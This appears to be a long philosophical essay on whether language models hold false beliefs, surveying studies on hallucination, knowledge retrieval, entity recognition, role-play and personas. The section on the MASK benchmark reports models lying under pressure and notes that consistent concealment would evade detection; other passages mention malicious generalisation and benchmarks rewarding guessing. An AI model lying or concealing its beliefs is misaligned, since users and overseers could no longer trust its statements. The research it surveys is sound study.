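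Knowing the decision improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and task, according to the main statistical test, though usually only slightly. It reduced the average error by about 5% or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, and by about 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. For some of the smaller figures, the true improvement could be zero. Only one of the 16 combinations showed decisions clearly moving in the wrong direction as the stated probability rose.

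Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model estimates the risk of heart disease at 0.3 for smokers and 0.1 for other people, and the chance that a certain patient smokes at 0.4. It should then estimate his risk at 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. Models often gave a different number, including models whose decisions followed their stated probabilities well. Yamin and colleagues point out that a clever enough deceiver could pass their kind of test, which limits what it can show about false belief.

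Pal and colleagues (2025) asked whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. According to Smolin and Wilder, they found that statements and actions were inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder also cite a paper by Chen and colleagues (2026) whose title describes language models as "not (consistently) Bayesian".

Two features of Smolin and Wilder's study make its results easier to reconcile with these findings. First, its kidney questions ask only whether the patient is ill. A model could give a probability of 0.6 to his being ill and 0.6 to his being healthy, although the two must sum to 1, and one hidden number could still predict every decision it made about him. Second, Smolin and Wilder told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, while the models that failed to learn from experiments answered without doing so.

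People break the rules of probability too, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. So an interpretationist can't demand perfect coherence, and it is hard to say how much is enough. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares this to the problem social scientists have faced when people in another culture behave strangely. The observer may have misunderstood them, or they may really be irrational. With a model, it may also be better to stop explaining the behaviour in terms of reasons. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that we shouldn't yet stop doing so for the strongest models, at least for simple decisions with a single unknown.

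### Grasping that one could be wrong

Davidson also made the stronger claim that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be false. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he imagines thinking that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. He is surprised that things aren't as he believed. To be surprised in this sense, he needs the idea of a belief that may differ from how things are.

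If Davidson is right, many creatures that seem to make mistakes have no false beliefs. He discusses Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't see this and stands barking up the oak. Davidson denies that the dog wrongly believes the cat is in the oak, though that is the natural way to describe it, partly because we can't say how the dog thinks of the tree. The oak may be the oldest tree in sight, but it seems pointless to ask whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight.

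Young children are a bigger problem for Davidson. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, a boy puts his chocolate in one cupboard, and his mother moves it while he is out. Most three-year-olds say that he will look in the new place, which suggests that they don't yet understand that he could have a false belief. But a three-year-old who doesn't see her own chocolate being moved will go to the wrong cupboard, and it seems obvious that she has a false belief about where it is. Defenders of Davidson would have to say that she only appears to have one, or that she understands more than the test reveals.

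*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of tests of whether language models recognise other people's false beliefs. A larger version, with 24 models and 13,000 questions, followed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. In one task the user states a belief and asks whether he has it: "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when X was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did considerably better when the false belief belonged to a third person.

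Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that the size of language models' apparent failure to separate what someone believes from what is true depends heavily on the verb. They put the same kind of question to ten open-weight models in 18 different phrasings. With "I believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but with "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better on false claims.

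Nguyen and Salim think the models were answering the wrong question, namely whether X is true. In about 43% of the samples of written reasoning they examined, the models mainly checked the facts. Those samples led to the right answer for only 25% of false claims, compared with 76% for the other samples. Instructing the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Instructing them to check facts lowered it to 37%.

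A low score on KaBLE is poor evidence that a model lacks the idea of a false belief, since adding one sentence to the prompt recovers much of the lost accuracy. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, which may behave differently. A high score isn't good evidence that a model has the idea either, because a model can answer "Do I believe that X?" correctly by repeating what the user has just said. In about 17% of the reasoning samples, the models mostly did that.

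The tests also don't address Davidson's requirement that a believer understand that its *own* beliefs may be false, because KaBLE's questions are about the user's beliefs. People who can recognise others' false beliefs can normally also understand that their own may be false. A system that learned from text might have only the first ability, since text contains many remarks about other people's mistakes. Gemini 3's statement "My internal clock was wrong" is about its own error, but apologies are also common in text, so the statement alone is weak evidence that it meets Davidson's requirement.

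A more telling test would be what a system does when one of its assumptions fails. Suppose a coding agent writes ten functions, four of which rely on dates being in the American format, and a test then shows that the dates are in the European format. If the agent repairs only those four, its behaviour reflects a difference between what it had assumed and what was true. An interpretationist could count this as something like Davidson's discovery about the coin. But a spreadsheet also recalculates exactly the cells that depend on a corrected figure, and nobody thinks it has grasped that it was wrong.

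## Which wrong answers are a model's own false beliefs

Suppose we ask a chatbot who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and it answers "Peano". Even if language models can have false beliefs, this answer needn't express one. A person who gave it might be guessing in a quiz, lying, or speaking a line in a play. Further questions can help to separate the possibilities, because each explanation predicts something different:

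| Why the answer was "Peano" | What we should then expect |
|---|---|
| A guess | Other names when we ask again in new conversations |
| Failed retrieval | "Gödel" when we reword the question or offer both names |
| Misrecognition | "I don't know" once we correct the state that marked the topic as familiar |
| A lie | "Gödel" when there is nothing to gain from saying "Peano" |
| A part being played | "Gödel" when the role ends |
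| A settled false belief | "Peano" throughout, and in decisions that depend on it |

Researchers often call all such answers "hallucinations", meaning fluent false statements that the input doesn't support, whatever their cause.

### Guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

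It would be odd to say the model believed each date in turn. If it gave every day of the year the same probability, it had a sensible degree of belief in 3 July, about 0.3%, and no false belief about the birthday. Its mistake was to state a date at all.

Even training text without a single error leads to such answers. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never seen. But the text contains many sentences that give a birthday, and pre-training rewards the model for producing dates about as often as the text does. To estimate how many birthdays are missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If many of the birthdays in a text occur there only once, there are probably many more that don't occur at all. Their lower bound on the error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

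error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question no other example answers. There are 364 wrong dates for each person. The last term, δ, measures one way the model's probabilities can differ from the text, and pre-training tends to make it small. Suppose there are 100 million examples, and 20 million of them each give the birthday of a person whose birthday appears in no other example. Then s is 0.2, and if δ is zero, the model will get at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0145 = 0.18, or 18%, of birthday questions wrong.

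A program could avoid these errors by answering questions from a fixed list and outputting "I don't know" for everything else. So guessing isn't inevitable, though this program would predict text very poorly.

Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests of models discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, so guessing never does worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

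p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a mistake costs three points, so someone who is 60% sure would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain.

The same rule could help identify guesses. If a model stops giving an answer when the penalty for mistakes rises, the answer was probably a guess. If it still gives the answer when a mistake loses nine points, it behaves as if it were more than 90% sure. This works only with models that follow the rule, and DeepSeek-V3 did not follow a simpler instruction. It also doesn't give a sharp boundary, since a guess doesn't become a belief at any particular value of p.

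### Failed retrieval

In other cases the right answer seems to be in the model but doesn't reach the output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested three small models from 2024 on about 1,700 questions about who wrote a book, married someone, made a product or released a record. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from the model and added the correct one if it hadn't appeared. They then measured the model's knowledge of the answer as

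K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

The score can be the probability that the model generates the answer, or the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues compared these two scores with the score from a probe of the model's activations.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight comparisons. The right answer scored higher in three of them when measured by the probability of generating it, in five when measured by the probability of "True", and in all eight when measured by the probe.

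Averaged across models and kinds of question, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best measure based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model never generated a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

This is quite close to Plato's aviary, where a man possesses the knowledge of twelve but takes hold of another bird. Gekhman and colleagues compare the model's failure to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The aviary failed as an explanation because the man also had to accept the bird in his hand as the one he wanted. A model can output "BMW" without comparing it with a stored answer, so Plato's regress needn't start. But then the model may not have made a false judgement and may only have failed to produce the right word.

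Gemma didn't simply know that the answer was Volvo, either. When Gekhman and colleagues had it check the answers, it gave "True" a probability of 98% for "Volvo Buses" and 94% for "BMW". The image of a bird that is either in the hand or not doesn't fit this case, because the model came close to endorsing two incompatible answers.

There is some reason to doubt the probe too, because both right answers contain "Volvo", a word from the question, and a probe that favoured repeated words would have done equally well on this example. Such a preference is unlikely to explain the results for questions about spouses and authors. There is also some evidence that what the probe found is useful. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21% to 24%, and when they added the correct answer wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32%.

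Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used behaviour to separate ignorance from failed retrieval. They asked three small models each question six times with a neutral prompt. If the right answer never appeared, they counted the model as ignorant. If it appeared every time, they counted the model as having the knowledge and asked again with a different prompt. One prompt told the model to be factual and precise, another contained typing errors and a story about a weak student, and another gave examples of wrong answers.

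The models got between 4% and 24% of these questions wrong, although they had just answered them correctly six times out of six. The examples of wrong answers caused the most errors. But even the instruction to be factual changed Llama's answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral's answer about the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

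Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models had made despite knowing the answer, but no more than about 3% of those that came from ignorance. The models may have been correcting something like a slip of the tongue, which people do without learning anything new. But other wordings of the instruction worked just as well, so perhaps almost any change to the prompt gives a model another chance to produce its usual answer. Either way, a model that nearly always answers "polar bear" probably doesn't hold the false belief that the answer is the Arctic fox.

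These experiments produce on demand the kind of lapse Prokopaki wanted explained, in which someone who knows a sum still gets it wrong. Something as irrelevant as a story about a student can trigger it. But the experiments don't explain why a particular story causes a lapse on a particular question.

### A familiar name without the fact

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a named person or thing. One feature was active for "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same features distinguished known from unknown names across basketball players, films, cities and songs.

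These features also affect what the model does. Gemma normally declines to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for known names, the model invented an answer. That result isn't typical, since strengthening this feature reduced refusals only slightly on average. When they strengthened the feature for unknown names, the smallest version of Gemma refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also refused to answer a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1.

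Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and features for known names suppress it. This suggests that some hallucinations arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact the user wants, so it produces a likely-looking answer. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a later study on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the work on Gemma beyond English. It finds the relevant features spread over several layers, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found that features around the ninth layer best separated known from unknown names.

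The invented answer about Wilson Brown is still a guess, and nothing suggests that the model has a settled opinion about him. But the feature that marks his name as known may misrepresent what the model can recall. The feature does well on Harding's test, since correcting it should lead the model to decline to answer, as the model did before anyone interfered. It is harder to tell whether the feature's function is to track what the model can recall or which names are common in text, because the two usually coincide.

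Anna took one man for another, and Plato explained such mistakes as fitting a perception to the wrong imprint in the wax. The model's mistake about Wilson Brown is more like thinking "I know that face" and then making up a name to go with it, which it could do without taking him for anyone else.

Socrates' first argument allows only knowing a thing and not knowing it, and sets aside learning and forgetting, so it leaves out the in-between case of a familiar name without the fact. The experiments mostly leave out such in-between cases too. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Simhi and colleagues describe knowledge as a spectrum but studied only its two ends. This makes the results clearer, but they tell us less about half-known names, where misrecognition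 seems most likely.

### Lies and parts

To identify a lie, we need evidence of what the speaker believes apart from the statement itself. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, try to obtain this for 1,500 propositions. One concerns whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The procedure is as follows:

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement.
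2. In separate prompts, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the question is yes-or-no, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each response gives.
4. If the neutral answers agree with one another but conflict with the statement under pressure, the result is a lie. If they conflict among themselves, the model has "no belief" and the statement doesn't count as a lie.

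The rates for ten widely used models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to later ones. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation gave more accurate neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were if anything less honest (−0.60). Counting only false statements would not have shown this difference.

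Ren and colleagues' result depends on treating a model's neutral answers as its beliefs, which they define as the answers it gives consistently when under no pressure to deceive. A sceptic like Hattiangadi or Schoubye would say that two sets of outputs conflict but no belief is involved. Even if models have beliefs, a model that consistently concealed something would pass as honest, because its neutral answers would match its lies. Ren and colleagues also inferred the intention to mislead from the design of the prompts, without checking for it in each case.

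Ren and colleagues offer some support for their reading. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether its statement had been true, its replies agreed with their verdicts 83.6% of the time. But those replies are outputs too, and the follow-up question was meant to take the model out of the role the prompt had given it, so some of these "lies" may have been role-play. Ren and colleagues avoided obviously fictional settings, where nobody would expect the truth, but a model writing as a company's spokesman is a borderline case. Whether we call that lying or acting, the statement is not evidence of a false belief.

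Role play is a larger problem if it is all that models do. Murray Shanahan and colleagues helped to develop the view that a model can play a vast range of characters. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain how one could conclude from this view that neither the model nor its characters have beliefs, because the model is a simulator, not an agent, and the characters are too short-lived to have minds. A chatbot's ordinary answers would then be lines spoken by a helpful assistant character, just as other answers are lines spoken by a Darwin character.

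Beckmann and Butlin think recent experiments show that some roles change a model more deeply than others. According to their survey, Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that a model can play a historical figure convincingly while its internal representations of what is true stay largely the same. If a model playing Darwin says that tiny particles from all over the body carry inherited traits, as Darwin proposed, but its internal states still represent this as false, it is acting. Models that had become broadly malicious after narrow training, for instance on insecure computer code, showed wider changes in both their representations of truth and their reasoning.

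Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that the activations that mark a claim as true or false can depend on which character is active. Beckmann and Butlin reconcile the two results by distinguishing shallow roles from stable "personas", such as the assistant. Their explanation seems plausible, though it rests on few studies. It also means that a truth probe trained on the assistant may misclassify claims when another persona is active.

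### Errors that survive the tests

Popular misconceptions are better candidates for settled false beliefs. Kalai and colleagues point out that training texts contain many factual errors and that models reproduce some of them, although later training removes many. There is no reason to expect an error repeated throughout the training texts to vary between conversations, as a guess does, or to disappear when the model stops playing a role. The model can also give the error a high probability and act on it.

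In the study of Gemma beyond English, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when answering in Arabic. If the same model gives Paris in English, as it presumably does, it resembles Kripke's Pierre, who calls London pretty in French and not pretty in English. Either a stored falsehood or a failure to retrieve in Arabic what the model has stored in English would explain the Dubai answer. We could ask in Arabic which country the tower is in, how to reach it from the Louvre, and whether Paris or Dubai is the better answer. If the model kept answering as if the tower were in Dubai, a retrieval failure would look less likely.

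Even an answer that passes every test in the table may only reflect what people say. A further test is to ask the model both who usually gets the credit for a theorem and who really proved it. A model that stores the popular opinion as an opinion should be able to give different answers. If it answers "Peano" to both and relies on that answer in other tasks, we have better reason to think it has the history wrong, though it may still have learned only what historians write.

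Gemini 3's wrong answer about the year is a fairly good candidate for a false belief. It wasn't much like a guess, because the model rejected news articles and images, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist evidence. It also wasn't a failure to retrieve the right year, because the model's training data ended in 2024 and didn't contain that answer. The model may still have been playing a role, such as a sceptic who has caught somebody faking evidence, and one conversation isn't enough to rule that out.

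Some wrong answers fit none of these descriptions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but in ten attempts the model answered two or three. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes the letters hard to count. A related model that wrote out the letters one at a time got the right answer. DeepSeek-V3's error came from doing a calculation badly, as people do when they add in their heads, and not from a missing or false stored fact.

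### The weights, the conversation or the persona

If a false belief remains after all this, something has to have it. One candidate is the model, meaning its weights and the way they combine. Beckmann and Butlin report several of Chalmers's objections to this. A model is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may run one conversation on machines in New York, Texas and California in turn, while each machine handles many conversations at once.

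In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of one conversation, and that the quasi-beliefs belong to these entities. He identifies each entity with a thread that can continue even if the company switches models partway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that such a switch brings in a new mind, if there are minds here at all.

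Their reason is that a conversation consists of more than its transcript. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that successive steps of a model's computation are too weakly connected for anything to persist through them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries a lot of information forward. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate connections to earlier tokens. Some of these connections carry plans. For example, when Claude rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", a feature for "rabbit" was active before it began the second line. A different model that took over after the first few words of that line would have those words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

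They also propose dividing things up by persona. In one experiment, they gave Qwen 3 a conversation in which it had drifted into claiming to be conscious. When they asked it who it was, it answered that it was a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then kept the text the same but shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, and it answered "language model" all ten times. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it suggests that a persona has an internal basis that persists through a conversation.

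One version of Beckmann and Butlin's proposal says that a new mind begins when the persona changes, even in the middle of a conversation. But the new persona can still draw on everything stored under the old one, and people survive drastic changes of character, as the railway worker Phineas Gage did after an iron rod went through his brain. Another version says that the same persona is one mind in every conversation where it appears. That mind could have contradictory beliefs at the same moment, because two users may have told it different things. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times, but a person can usually remember the earlier belief, while no memory connects the two conversations.

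These choices affect how many errors there are. Suppose 1,000 people ask Gemini 3 for the year with the search tool off, and each gets the answer 2024. If each conversation is a separate bearer of the belief, there are 1,000 mistakes, but if the bearer is the assistant persona across all conversations, there is only one. Counting one mistake seems more natural when the error comes from the weights and returns in every new conversation. That count fits Karpathy's exchange less well, because the search results changed the answer only in his conversation.

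The conversation is also the better choice when the error comes from the text in front of the model. If a user writes that Greg lives in France and the model then treats him as living in Italy, other conversations played no part in the error. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's estimates depend partly on the reasoning it has already written, so its estimates can differ between conversations that start from the same facts. Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single answer may be right for every purpose. For false belief, it may be enough to ask what we would have to change to remove the error. We would have to change the contents of one conversation to remove the error about Greg, and probably the weights to remove the one that places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.
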